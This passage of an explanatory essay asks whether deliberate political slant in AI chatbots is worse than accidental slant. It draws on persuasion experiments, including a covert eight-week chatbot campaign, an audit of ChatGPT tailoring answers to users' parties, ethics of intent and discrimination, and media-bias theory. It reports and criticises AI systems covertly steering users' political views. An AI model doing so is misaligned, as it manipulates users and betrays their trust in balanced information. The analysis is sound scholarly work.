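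That headline figure makes the effect look larger than it was, because it counts even a slight lean towards a candidate, such as a move from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale, as a full vote. The average shift on the scale was 1.6 points. Potter and colleagues also had 240 voters write down their political thoughts without talking to a model. Compared with this group, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

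They also don't show that the slant caused it, because more slant didn't always mean more effect. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved Trump supporters the least, by 0.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4 and 3.5 for Claude. Some of these supporters complained about the obvious lean and held to their views. Among neutral voters, Llama 3 had the most influence.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans accurate summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read one by GPT-4o, either in its default style or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Everyone then gave their views on related issues, scored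 from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The unintended slant had half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant and about the same effect as the deliberate conservative one, but in the opposite direction. Wikipedia is the baseline only because Shu and colleagues chose it, and they tested only two events. Still, this is the best evidence for the argument from effects, because the unintended slant moved readers about as far as one of the deliberate slants did.

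The best evidence on the other side comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They picked models whose survey answers leaned clearly one way on guns, immigration, policing or taxes. In three-minute chats with 1,523 Americans, the models either argued an assigned side or simply discussed the topic. Only the system prompt differed. Telling a model to argue raised its influence by 10.6 percentage points. Without that instruction, the models moved people by −0.2 points, which is effectively zero, and the data rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had preregistered as meaningful.

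That does not necessarily mean accidental slant is harmless. Conversations with the instructed models ended on the assigned side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the other models, the rate expected by chance. But a model that picks the liberal option in a survey may discuss the same issue evenly in a chat. If so, people's views stayed the same because the chats contained little slant to respond to, which is what we would expect if the argument from effects is right.

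For the same reason, the 8 to 11 points in *Science* and the 2 points in *Hidden Persuaders* don't show that deliberate slant is several times worse. The studies used different countries, questions and scales and, most importantly, different strengths of slant. None of them compared a planned slant with an unplanned one of equal strength. They do show that arguing hard for a side has a much larger effect than leaning towards one, but an owner can order either.

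### Slant in ordinary use

An owner who wants to hide a slant can't have the chatbot spend nine minutes arguing with people who asked about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such an owner could achieve. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

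The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another part of the group had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question, the hidden campaign made a difference of 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation made a difference of 21 points.

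One reason was that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068, since a passing mention is a weak form of persuasion. People also partly noticed. They rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

This should lower estimates of what a secret order achieves through a system prompt alone. It may lower estimates for accidental slant too, since that also appears only when politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

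Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that even small effects "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots". *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased. However, in the only long test in politics so far, Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and saw no clear growth in the effects.

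### The Princeton audit

In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which weren't shown the memory setting, then scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

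With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026). The shift seems to be in emphasis, because sources and tone barely changed. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate, both with memory on. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a balanced answer without memory and a recommendation to vote Democratic with it.

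The project says these results are preliminary and may change. The audit measured answers, not effects on voters, so nobody knows whether the shift affected any votes. If it did, it most likely reinforced what people already thought, and only slightly, because the shift was a tenth of a point.

OpenAI intends ChatGPT to tailor its answers to what is stored in its memory, but nothing suggests that the company wanted the tailoring to extend to party politics. Its own published list of political biases includes amplifying the user's stance. The political tailoring is probably a side effect of a deliberate feature, as with Gemini's pictures. It was foreseeable, since a year earlier Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, had set up ChatGPT accounts with different political personas to study how memory and custom instructions alter its answers. If the Princeton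 result holds up and OpenAI leaves the behaviour alone, it becomes tolerated slant.

This kind of slant also varies with the user's politics. Democrats get answers slightly to the left and Republicans get answers slightly to the right, so the slant could average out to zero across all users. A test that uses only new accounts would miss it.

### Aim, adjustment and return

Over months, intent can matter in ways that can't be seen by comparing single answers or conversations, because an intended slant has someone maintaining it.

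Someone who slants a model deliberately can choose the target. Targeting by topic is well documented: the Grok edit of May 2025 concerned a single subject, and Chinese models refuse far more often on the topics that regulators care about. It is plausible that a developer could also target a particular election, since nothing technical prevents it, but there is no known case of a developer doing so.

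An uneven slant doesn't prove that anyone made it uneven on purpose, however. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models are to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, climate and welfare but between the two parties on guns, immigration and taxes. Presumably nobody planned that pattern. But an accidental slant is unlikely to appear in October in the states with close races and vanish in November.

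Tailoring persuasion to individuals seems to gain less than people fear. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by an average of 0.43 points. Potter and colleagues calculated that if Trump supporters had talked only to GPT-4 and everyone else only to Llama 3, the margin would have moved by 7.2 points instead of 3.9. But they chose that pairing after seeing which models had worked on whom, so the figure is higher than a real campaign could expect.

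Someone who slants a system on purpose can also adjust the slant when it isn't working. Velez and colleagues, for example, found five weeks into their experiment that only a third of the targeted users had come across the message. They added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and within three weeks the share had almost doubled. They also had a second AI model cut closing paragraphs in which the mention of basic income sounded forced. A company could do all of this with more data and more patience. When a slant is emergent, nobody checks whether it reaches users. Even with these adjustments, the effect in the experiment was only 0.034.

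When it comes to repair, intent is useful mainly for predicting whether a company will fix a slant and keep it fixed. A company that never wanted the slant has good reason to do both, and methods exist. Potter and colleagues, for example, reduced the lean of two Llama models by adjusting their internal representations. An owner who ordered the slant has a reason to bring it back in a subtler form once people stop paying attention. That is a sound inference about incentives, but there is little evidence for it. The closest case is Grok's second unauthorised prompt change, which shows that xAI's first fix didn't prevent another, but not that the company was behind the second.

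Emergent slant is also likely to return if a developer patches one model and then trains the next on the same data with the same kind of raters. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for probing models repeatedly over time and recording their answers, which makes sense whatever the cause of the slant. If a slant returns with a new model, that suggests the training process caused it, while a return overnight with no new model suggests that someone intervened deliberately, or at least that a setting changed.

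### A lean that many companies share

Accidental slant may reach more people than deliberate slant, because a habit shared across the industry affects nearly everyone who uses a chatbot, while a secret order at one company affects that company's users.

The evidence that mainstream models share a lean is strong. Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote 100 times each between Biden and Trump, and 16 chose Biden every time. Aldahoul and colleagues gave survey questions to 41 models, and all of them fell on the Democratic side of the scale for American voters, though many look moderate next to members of Congress. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on German politics and also found a left lean, with no significant influence from where a model came from.

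Because the chat experiment showed that survey answers can mislead, Aldahoul and colleagues also gave models from five other companies 883 political questions that ChatGPT users had asked. Three AI judges rated most answers neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The gap was 7 percentage points of all answers for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

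It is less certain why models share this lean. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* raises the possibility that models with overlapping training data share biases. Like Rozado, Aldahoul and colleagues found a leftward jump between base models and finished chatbots. In the three model families they compared, the chatbots all ended up close to strong Democrats, which points to similar post-training more than to similar web text.

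A shared lean matters because users can't escape it by switching chatbots. It also makes it less likely that differently slanted chatbots will balance each other out across the market. Suppose 100,000 voters in the rent-control city use chatbots, and a tenth of them use one company's. If that company orders a slant that changes the votes of 3% of its users, it changes 300 votes. An accidental lean common to every chatbot would change 1,000 votes even if it affected only 1% of users.

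The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is a guess. Potter and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of about that size, at least straight after a conversation about the candidates, but Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect. So although the shared lean is a fact, the larger harm from it is still only plausible.

Deliberate slant can also spread widely. China's rules apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the public there, so the slant they require is deliberate and shared across companies. A page planted on the open web can likewise turn up in any chatbot that searches the web. How far a slant spreads depends on how many companies are exposed to its cause, and a law or a propaganda campaign can affect as many companies as a dataset can.

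## Does intent make slant wrong, or only make someone more to blame?

If a deliberately slanted answer and an accidentally slanted one change a reader's opinion equally, any moral difference between them must lie elsewhere. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether intent makes such a difference, mostly using cases in which somebody dies. Their dispute depends on distinguishing whether a person may do something, which they call permissibility, from how much blame the person deserves for doing it. Arguments about chatbots tend to confuse the two. Intent plainly affects blame, but it is much less clear whether it affects permissibility.

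### Aims and side effects

The classic argument that intent can make an act wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. He held that a man may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a 1949 version with four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

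The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect has two bomber pilots on the right side of a war. One destroys an arms factory, knowing the blast will kill some civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the doctrine, the first pilot may be acting permissibly, but the second is not.

The doctrine applies here only by analogy, because lopsided advice about a ballot measure is a much smaller harm than a death. The owner in history A secretly orders a slant towards rent control as a means of getting the measure passed, and so wants voters to get a one-sided picture. If a company only wanted a more decisive chatbot, the slant is a side effect even if the company foresaw it, and the company may have done nothing wrong.

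However, the doctrine still requires a proportionate reason for causing a bad effect that someone foresaw but didn't intend. This is why a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some burden themselves to reduce it. So the company needs a good reason for wanting a decisive chatbot, and it should at least look for a way to make it decisive without the slant.

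It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to give answers that users rate highly. Most of its users are tenants, and tenants give high ratings to answers that favour rent control. The company can say that it aimed only at good ratings and that the slant was a side effect, but the slant could also be seen as a means, because favouring rent control is how the ratings went up. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two and agreed on none of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the doctrine to AI, where developers routinely train for one thing and get another as well.

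### The pilot who looks inward

In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. A believer in double effect would have to reply that it depends on his intention. Thomson finds this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by "looking inward".

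Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he takes to be poison, but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, because she needs it to live, but that he is gravely at fault if he does. A person can be at fault for doing something permissible, and can also do something wrong without being at fault. She concludes that intention has no bearing on permissibility.

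Suppose Alfred owns an AI company whose chatbot has picked up a lean against rent control from web text, and nobody has noticed. He secretly orders staff to tilt it in favour of rent control. The two leans cancel out, and voters get balanced answers for the first time. By Thomson's reasoning, the company may release the new version, but Alfred still deserves contempt for trying to rig it. That seems right about the release, but it is harder to accept that the order was permissible, since Alfred had no idea it would do any good.

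T. M. Scanlon, in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy, 2000), agrees with Thomson about the pilots and tries to explain why so many people have thought otherwise. We use moral principles to decide what to do, and afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, we can fairly criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason, but breaking the promise was wrong because he had made it. Terror bombing is likewise wrong because killing civilians to demoralise a country lacks the justification that destroying a factory can provide, and the pilot's state of mind is not part of what makes it wrong.

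On this view, an engineer deciding whether to release a model that argues for rent control 70 times out of 100 should ask how one-sided the answers are, what users believe about them and what fixing them would take. How the slant arose matters only if it helps answer one of those questions.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the older view but admits that it is probably now a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw younger philosophers dismiss double effect in a footnote. He replies to Thomson that a pilot who is still deciding generally has no settled intention to inspect. A pilot who already plans to kill the children is really asking whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and both sides agree that the reason can't justify dropping them.

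McMahan also answers Frances Kamm, who argues that the terror bomber's intention gives his victims no ground for complaint that the other pilot's victims lack. In his example, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. But it seems you may not shoot him yourself a moment earlier so that his organs reach other patients undamaged, even though he would be no worse off. The man apparently has a right that depends on a fact about you, which is whether you kill him or let someone else do it. Critics who accept this can't dismiss intentions as irrelevant merely because they are facts about the agent.

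This is a good argument against ruling intent out in advance, but it doesn't show which right an intended slant would violate. The most likely candidate is a right not to be misled, and a voter reading three paragraphs about rent control has no right at stake as strong as the right not to be killed.

### What users take for granted

Scanlon himself allows that intentions sometimes matter, and his examples involve misplaced trust. In one, a man tells a close friend about his plans to run for office and the strategy he will use. She lets him talk, although she intends to run for the same post. In another, a man tells his troubles to a friend who is privately working out how to turn them into a comic novel. Listening to a friend is normally permissible, but here it is wrong because the speaker would stop if he knew what the listener intended. For Scanlon, the basic wrong is letting someone continue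 under a false assumption, and the listener's intention matters only because the assumption is about that intention.

Scanlon returned to the subject in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) identifies three ways that intention can affect permissibility on the book's account. Someone's intention can help predict what they will do next. People can misrepresent their reasons for acting, as when someone feigns concern for a rich relative's health to benefit from the will. And people can enter a relationship only because they assume the other person has certain motives, as the relative does when being generous.

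Lillehammer argues that the aim of an act can be part of what the act is, and so part of why it is wrong. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, about a talent contest in which you failed dismally. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but I tell it purely to humiliate you. On Lillehammer's view, anyone who understands the act as humiliation already knows why it is wrong. A chatbot whose owner made it ridicule one party's voters for fun might be a similar case. Most political slant is different, because its owner would be content to change people's minds without hurting their feelings.

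History A fits Scanlon's exception closely. People ask the chatbot about rent control on the understanding that the company is trying to inform them, so the owner is like the friend with a secret campaign. The owner also acts wrongly under double effect, but Scanlon's explanation is better because it shows who has a complaint and what would remove it. If the company told its users what the owner was doing, they could decide whether to keep asking.

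The company in history B intends to favour rent control just as firmly as the owner in A does, but it told users so by publishing its stance. Neither view gives much reason to object to this, provided that users can find the disclosure. Open advocacy doesn't break any understanding with users, and it isn't the kind of bad effect that needs an excuse. The moral difference between A and B therefore comes from concealment.

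History D, in which the model absorbed the balance of its web text, is harder to judge because it depends on what users assume. If they assume that the company is *trying* to be even-handed, D's company has met their expectation and A's has not. If they assume that the answers *are* even-handed, neither company has met it, though D's doesn't know this. Most users have probably never separated the two assumptions. A company can partly settle which one they make by what it announces. Publishing even-handedness as a training goal encourages people to rely on the company's efforts, while advertising neutral answers encourages them to rely on the result.

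### What makes discrimination wrong

Scanlon also makes an exception for discrimination. An employer may be free to dismiss someone for many reasons, but not because she is a woman. Philosophers who study discrimination have therefore had to work out what a bad attitude adds to an act, and what is still wrong with the act without one.

Political opinion differs from race and sex, though Simpson (2025) argues in *Should Political Discrimination be Unlawful?* that a democracy should protect people from disadvantage over their political affiliation. The analogy is also weaker when a chatbot favours a position, such as rent control, because this treats people unequally only indirectly. It is strongest when a system refuses requests from one side or gives that side's supporters worse help.

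The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a boss who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his motive, and women as a group are no worse off. Has he wronged her?

In 1992 Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is wrong because the discriminator falsely judges the victim to have lower moral worth. The boss plainly makes this judgement. On this account, unintended slant would wrong nobody, but most deliberate slant wouldn't either. The owner in history A, for example, may regard landlords as the moral equals of tenants and just think they are mistaken about housing. Alexander has since given up the theory and now accepts the general argument that attitudes reflect on a person's character without making the act impermissible.

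Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen judges wrongness by harm, and counts harm as worse when it falls on people who are already badly off. He can say that the boss in the test case has a rotten character but did not act wrongly. On this view, a slant's origin matters only through its effects. A slant against poor tenants would also be worse than an equally large slant against landlords, a difference that no test of symmetry would detect. Critics object that one person's contribution to social inequality is usually too small to make a difference. That objection is weaker for a company that answers millions of questions, although the measured effects of ordinary slant on opinion are also small.

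Deborah Hellman asks whether an act demeans someone, which depends on its public meaning and the power of the person doing it. It doesn't depend on the person's private thoughts. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the words could demean people regardless of what xAI wanted its new prompt to do. A mild slant on rent control demeans nobody, even if the AI's owner secretly ordered it. The standard objection to Hellman's view is the case of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the word harms no one and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to say what was wrong with using it.

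Hellman gives a different account of neutral rules that have unequal effects, arguing that they can compound an earlier injustice. For example, an employer who selects by schooling may add to the harm done when schools shut out a minority. Similarly, an American company that trains a chatbot on text from which a state has censored its critics could extend the effects of that censorship to new readers, without ever meaning to help the state.

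Benjamin Eidelson thinks the wrong lies in how a person deliberates. The boss treated a woman's interests as less important because of her sex, and that is disrespectful even if she ended up better off. Eidelson denies that unequal effects alone amount to discrimination, though he thinks the law may have good reasons to prohibit them. So he would not call an unnoticed slant discriminatory. But he also holds that respect requires trying to find out what other people's interests are, and a company that never looks has not tried.

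Sophia Moreau goes further and treats unjustified unequal effects as a kind of negligence, in which someone fails to give equal importance to the interests of the people affected. This bears on history C, where the raters' preferences got into the system unnoticed. One way to apply Moreau's idea is to ask whether the company would have checked its raters if their habits had threatened its revenue. If so, it could have checked and did not think the users' interests were worth the effort.

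Two recent proposals fall between these positions. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, identify bias as the wrong that cases of wrongful discrimination have in common, which seems to leave room for bias that nobody chose. Dinur, in *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination*, argues that unintentional discrimination is already wrong and that intent makes it worse, because someone who discriminates intentionally treats a degrading belief as a reason to act and so endorses it. Dinur's claim is about the act as well as the person, though the analysis covers only individuals in private life. The claim would fit an owner who slants a chatbot out of contempt for some group. It does much less to explain a lean on housing policy, which need not involve a degrading belief.

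### Deceiving and manipulating without meaning to

Lying has to be deliberate, although people often mislead each other by accident. Many definitions of disinformation also require an intent to deceive. In *What Is Disinformation?* (2015), Don Fallis, a philosopher of information, defines it more broadly as misleading information that has the *function* of misleading people. That function can come from an intention or from a pattern of benefit, as when someone spreads false conspiracy theories they sincerely believe, benefits from the people who believe them, and continues because of that benefit.

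This definition covers some slants that nobody planned. Suppose that at the company with the tenant users, the one-sided answers mislead people, misled users give higher ratings, and training preserves the answers because of those ratings. The answers then arguably have the function of misleading, although no one at the company wanted to deceive anyone. History D is different because a lean absorbed from web text persists whether or not anyone gains from it.

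Michael Klenk relaxes a different requirement in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He argues that a manipulator aims to influence someone but need not aim to mislead them. The influence is manipulative because the manipulator doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see the reasons that bear on the choice. A salesman who says whatever will make the sale is manipulative even when what he says is true.

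History B can be wrong on Klenk's view, though it is mostly acceptable on Scanlon's. A company with a published stance in favour of rent control might train its chatbot on whatever wins votes, without caring whether the arguments are good. On Klenk's view, the company is manipulating its users even though they know which side it is on. Careless persuasion can be manipulative under Klenk's definition, but there must be an attempt to persuade, so the definition does not cover the company in D, which has no aim to influence anyone's view of rent control.

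Fallis and Klenk therefore judge unplanned slant differently. A company that trains its AI system for high ratings, with no interest in its users' opinions, could produce disinformation in Fallis's sense without manipulating those users about politics in Klenk's sense. Neither account makes the answer depend on whether anyone intended to deceive.

### Not knowing, and finding out

"We didn't know" is a good excuse only if the ignorance was itself excusable. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful treatment from the doctor's earlier failure to inform himself, and asks how much he can be blamed for the treatment because of that failure.

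In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. If a person is to blame for an ignorant act only because of some earlier lapse, and that lapse was also ignorant, we must keep looking further back until we find a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Such moments are hard to identify. Rosen's argument would probably clear the company in history C, because nobody there decided to neglect the raters' politics.

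Moreau's account of negligence supports the opposite conclusion, and it fits companies better. A busy person can honestly fail to think of something, but a company can assign someone to think of it. A developer that tests its model for dozens of other faults has to decide which faults to test for.

In history E the company finds the lean and leaves it in place. From then on, it is choosing to keep what began as an accident. This is more than a failure to act, because the company goes on producing the answers every day. Similarly, in Scanlon's example of the rival candidates, the friend does nothing wrong by being in the conversation when it starts, but she is wrong to let it continue when she knows that he is relying on a false assumption about her.

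Knowing about a slant is still different from intending it. If the company would accept a free and perfect repair, the slant is a side effect that it tolerates because a real repair is expensive or risky. Under the doctrine of double effect, the question is then whether that is a good enough reason to leave the slant in place. Sometimes it will be, at least for a while, since a hasty correction can introduce new errors. But a warning to users is easy to give, so a company that offers neither a repair nor a warning has a weak case. If the company would refuse even the free repair because it has come to like the slant, it now intends it, and history E has become history A even though the code is unchanged.

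If learning about a slant creates a duty to act, a company has a reason not to run the test. Unlike a team that is honestly unaware of the slant, a manager who avoids the results so he can say he never saw them has chosen to risk giving users slanted answers in order to protect himself. Morally, he seems at least as bad as a manager who reads the report and does nothing, because the second manager has left a record that others can act on.

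### A decision that nobody favoured

Some philosophers think a company can hold an intention that none of its members holds. Christian List and Philip Pettit base the best-known argument for this, in *Group Agency* (2011), on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers agree that the company will tilt its chatbot towards rent control if three things are true: the evidence favours rent control, a chatbot should argue for whatever the evidence favours, and customers won't object. They vote on each point separately.

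| Manager | Evidence favours it | Chatbot should argue for it | Customers won't object | Tilt the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company's own procedure commits it to the slant, even though all three managers oppose going ahead. Anyone who infers the company's decision from its managers' opinions will get it wrong.

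The example shows that a company can have a policy that nobody in charge favours, but not that a slant can be intended when nobody knows about it. An engineer still has to write the instruction, and she will know its purpose and aim to achieve it, whatever she thinks of rent control.

A more common problem is that employees don't share what they know. For example, the people who hire raters may know that most of them belong to one tenants' network, while the people who run tests know that answers about housing have shifted. If the two groups don't talk, no single employee has the facts needed to find the cause, even though the company as a whole does. This looks more like negligence in how the company is organised than a corporate intention, because nobody aimed to shift the answers. The blame belongs mainly to whoever organised the company that way.

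### What people in fact judge

McMahan points out that many philosophers who deny that intent is relevant appeal to common moral intuitions to defend their position. Psychologists have tested some of those intuitions, and the results don't entirely fit the claim that intent affects only blame.

In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman gave people short stories that varied what a person wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one, a student welds metal with a partner, and the versions differ in whether she wants to burn the partner's hand, whether she expects to, and whether she does. Judgements of whether the act was wrong or permissible depended mostly on her mental state. Whether anyone got hurt mattered considerably more to judgements of blame and punishment. This pattern is nearly the opposite of Thomson's view, on which permissibility depends on the facts and intention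 affects fault. People may be mistaken, but an argument that rests on intuitions about Alfred and the pilot can't simply ignore these judgements.

An algorithm has no ill will, and that seems to make people less angry when it discriminates. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told Americans about an invented technology firm that hired almost no women. Some read that a human specialist had scored women's applications lower, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. In the main analysis of 770 people, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 among those who read about the human and 61.1 among those who read about the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

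The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, all found an effect in the same direction, of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers the gap was smaller in absolute terms, 6.60 against 6.16 on a seven-point scale. It appeared only among those who said they knew at least an average amount about AI.

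The third study, which asked about anger at the firm itself, suggests that using an algorithm does little to protect a company from anger over discrimination. Before hearing of any discrimination, people were already angrier at the firm that used an algorithm (23.6) than at the one that used a human (11.4). Afterwards the figures were 64.5 and 60.2, a difference that could be chance. Anger at the firm with the algorithm rose less, but it started higher and ended at about the same level. In a fourth study, people who compared two firms side by side criticised the one with the algorithm slightly less, but also praised it less when its algorithm favoured women.

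Even the basic finding is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people that found the opposite pattern in perceived prejudice. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. All of these experiments concern discrimination rather than political slant, and people may be readier to suspect the owner of a politically slanted system.

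People may also be readier to see intent when they dislike the result. Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit, after hearing that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. His attitude was the same in both versions, and it closely resembles that of a company that finds a lean in its chatbot and releases it anyway. If the chatbot favours tenants, a landlord will probably say the company slanted its answers on purpose, while a tenant who likes the answers may well call the slant an accident.

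## How do media ethics and broadcasting rules treat bias nobody meant?

Viewers have argued with television networks for decades about whether slant was intended, as people now do about chatbots. Scholars who study news have never agreed on whether unintended slant is bias at all. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a literature review, reports that the field lacks a precise and unified definition of bias.

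### Must bias be wilful?

Williams proposed the strictest definition of media bias in 1975. According to *Automated identification of media bias in news articles* (Hamborg, Donnay and Gipp, 2018), Williams required bias to be intentional, meaning that it reflects a conscious choice, and sustained rather than an isolated incident. *Public Perceptions of Media Bias* (Quackenbush, 2013) adds that the behaviour must blatantly challenge widely held conventions. This may be a loose paraphrase of Williams, since taken literally it would exclude a newspaper that hid its slant well. Slant, in the sense used for chatbots, also has to be sustained, but it doesn't have to be intentional.

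Hamborg and colleagues adopt Williams's definition and set aside unintentional sources of bias, such as giving more space to events close to home. But the rest of their review depends very little on intent. They list the forms bias takes, including which events an outlet covers, which facts it leaves out and which words it chooses ("coalition forces" or "invading forces"). A reader can spot all of these without knowing what the journalist intended.

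*Unraveling Media Perspectives* (Weber, 2025) builds on the same catalogue but drops the requirement of intent. Weber assumes that people are inevitably biased, so the news they write is biased too, as are language models trained on what people write. The forms of bias are the same whatever the motive, even when there is none.

Most measurement in the field looks at content and does not require knowing what an editor was thinking. A meta-analysis by D'Alessio and Allen combined 59 studies of US presidential campaigns since 1948. It classified bias by which party's stories an outlet selects, how much coverage each party gets, and how favourable the coverage is. It found no significant bias in newspapers, virtually none in newsmagazines, and small, probably insubstantial biases in network television.

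Part of the dispute is only about the word "bias." Anyone who accepts Williams's definition, under which bias must be intended, still needs another name for an unplanned lean and still has to decide what to do about it. But many people understand the word as Williams did, so a researcher who uses it for a statistical pattern will often seem to be accusing somebody of planning it.

### The liar and the medium

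In *Bias in the News* (1976), Hofstetter had to address an accusation of this kind, Vice-President Spiro Agnew's charge that a liberal elite ran television news. Hofstetter's team classified 4,349 stories from the three big US networks' weekday evening news over 17 weeks of the 1972 presidential campaign.

Hofstetter separates lying from distortion. To support a charge of lying, a critic needs an independent, authoritative account of the facts and evidence that the reporter, or somebody else who worked on the story, knew the story differed from that account. If a dozen reporters agree with each other and one disagrees, that doesn't prove he is lying, or even wrong. Distortion is an easier charge to bring because it can be "purposeful or inadvertent". It depends on whether reasonably attentive and intelligent listeners would get the wrong idea.

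He then divides bias by its source. Political bias comes from the partisan views of the people who make the news. Structural bias comes from the medium and its commercial incentives, such as the need for drama and the short time available for even the biggest story. Structural bias can hurt a candidate even if nobody dislikes him. John Schmitz, the candidate of the small American Independent Party, got less than 1% of the stories about presidential candidates in 1972 because the networks thought he would not affect the result and most viewers want to hear about people who can win.

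The distinction between political and structural bias does not quite match the one between intended and unintended bias. A reporter's politics can colour a story without the reporter noticing, so political bias can be unintended. A producer who picks the most dramatic clip does so on purpose, but the resulting bias is structural.

Hofstetter had no interviews about motives, so he compared the three networks. If they all covered a topic in the same way, he took that as a sign of structural bias, and if they differed, he considered political bias more likely. He recognized that all three newsrooms might share the same politics. He replied that this might explain broad similarities but not similarities of detail, and that most of the coverage was neutral anyway. He admitted that these arguments "are not completely satisfactory".

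Tests like Hofstetter's would be even less satisfactory for chatbots. By his test, the left lean that mainstream models share looks structural and Grok's sudden focus on South Africa looks political, and both conclusions seem right. But Chinese models also resemble each other, because a law requires their omissions. Two honest companies that use different raters could also produce models with different leans, and the test would wrongly label those leans political.

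### Four types of bias

The communication theorist Denis McQuail made intent one side of a grid and openness the other. *Media and Society*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces it. Four of the six ways in which a chatbot might come to favour rent control fit easily:

| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Partisanship: the published editorial stance (B) | Propaganda: the owner's secret order (A) |
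| Unintended | Unwitting bias: none of the six | Ideology: the raters' preferences (C) and the balance of the bulk text (D) |

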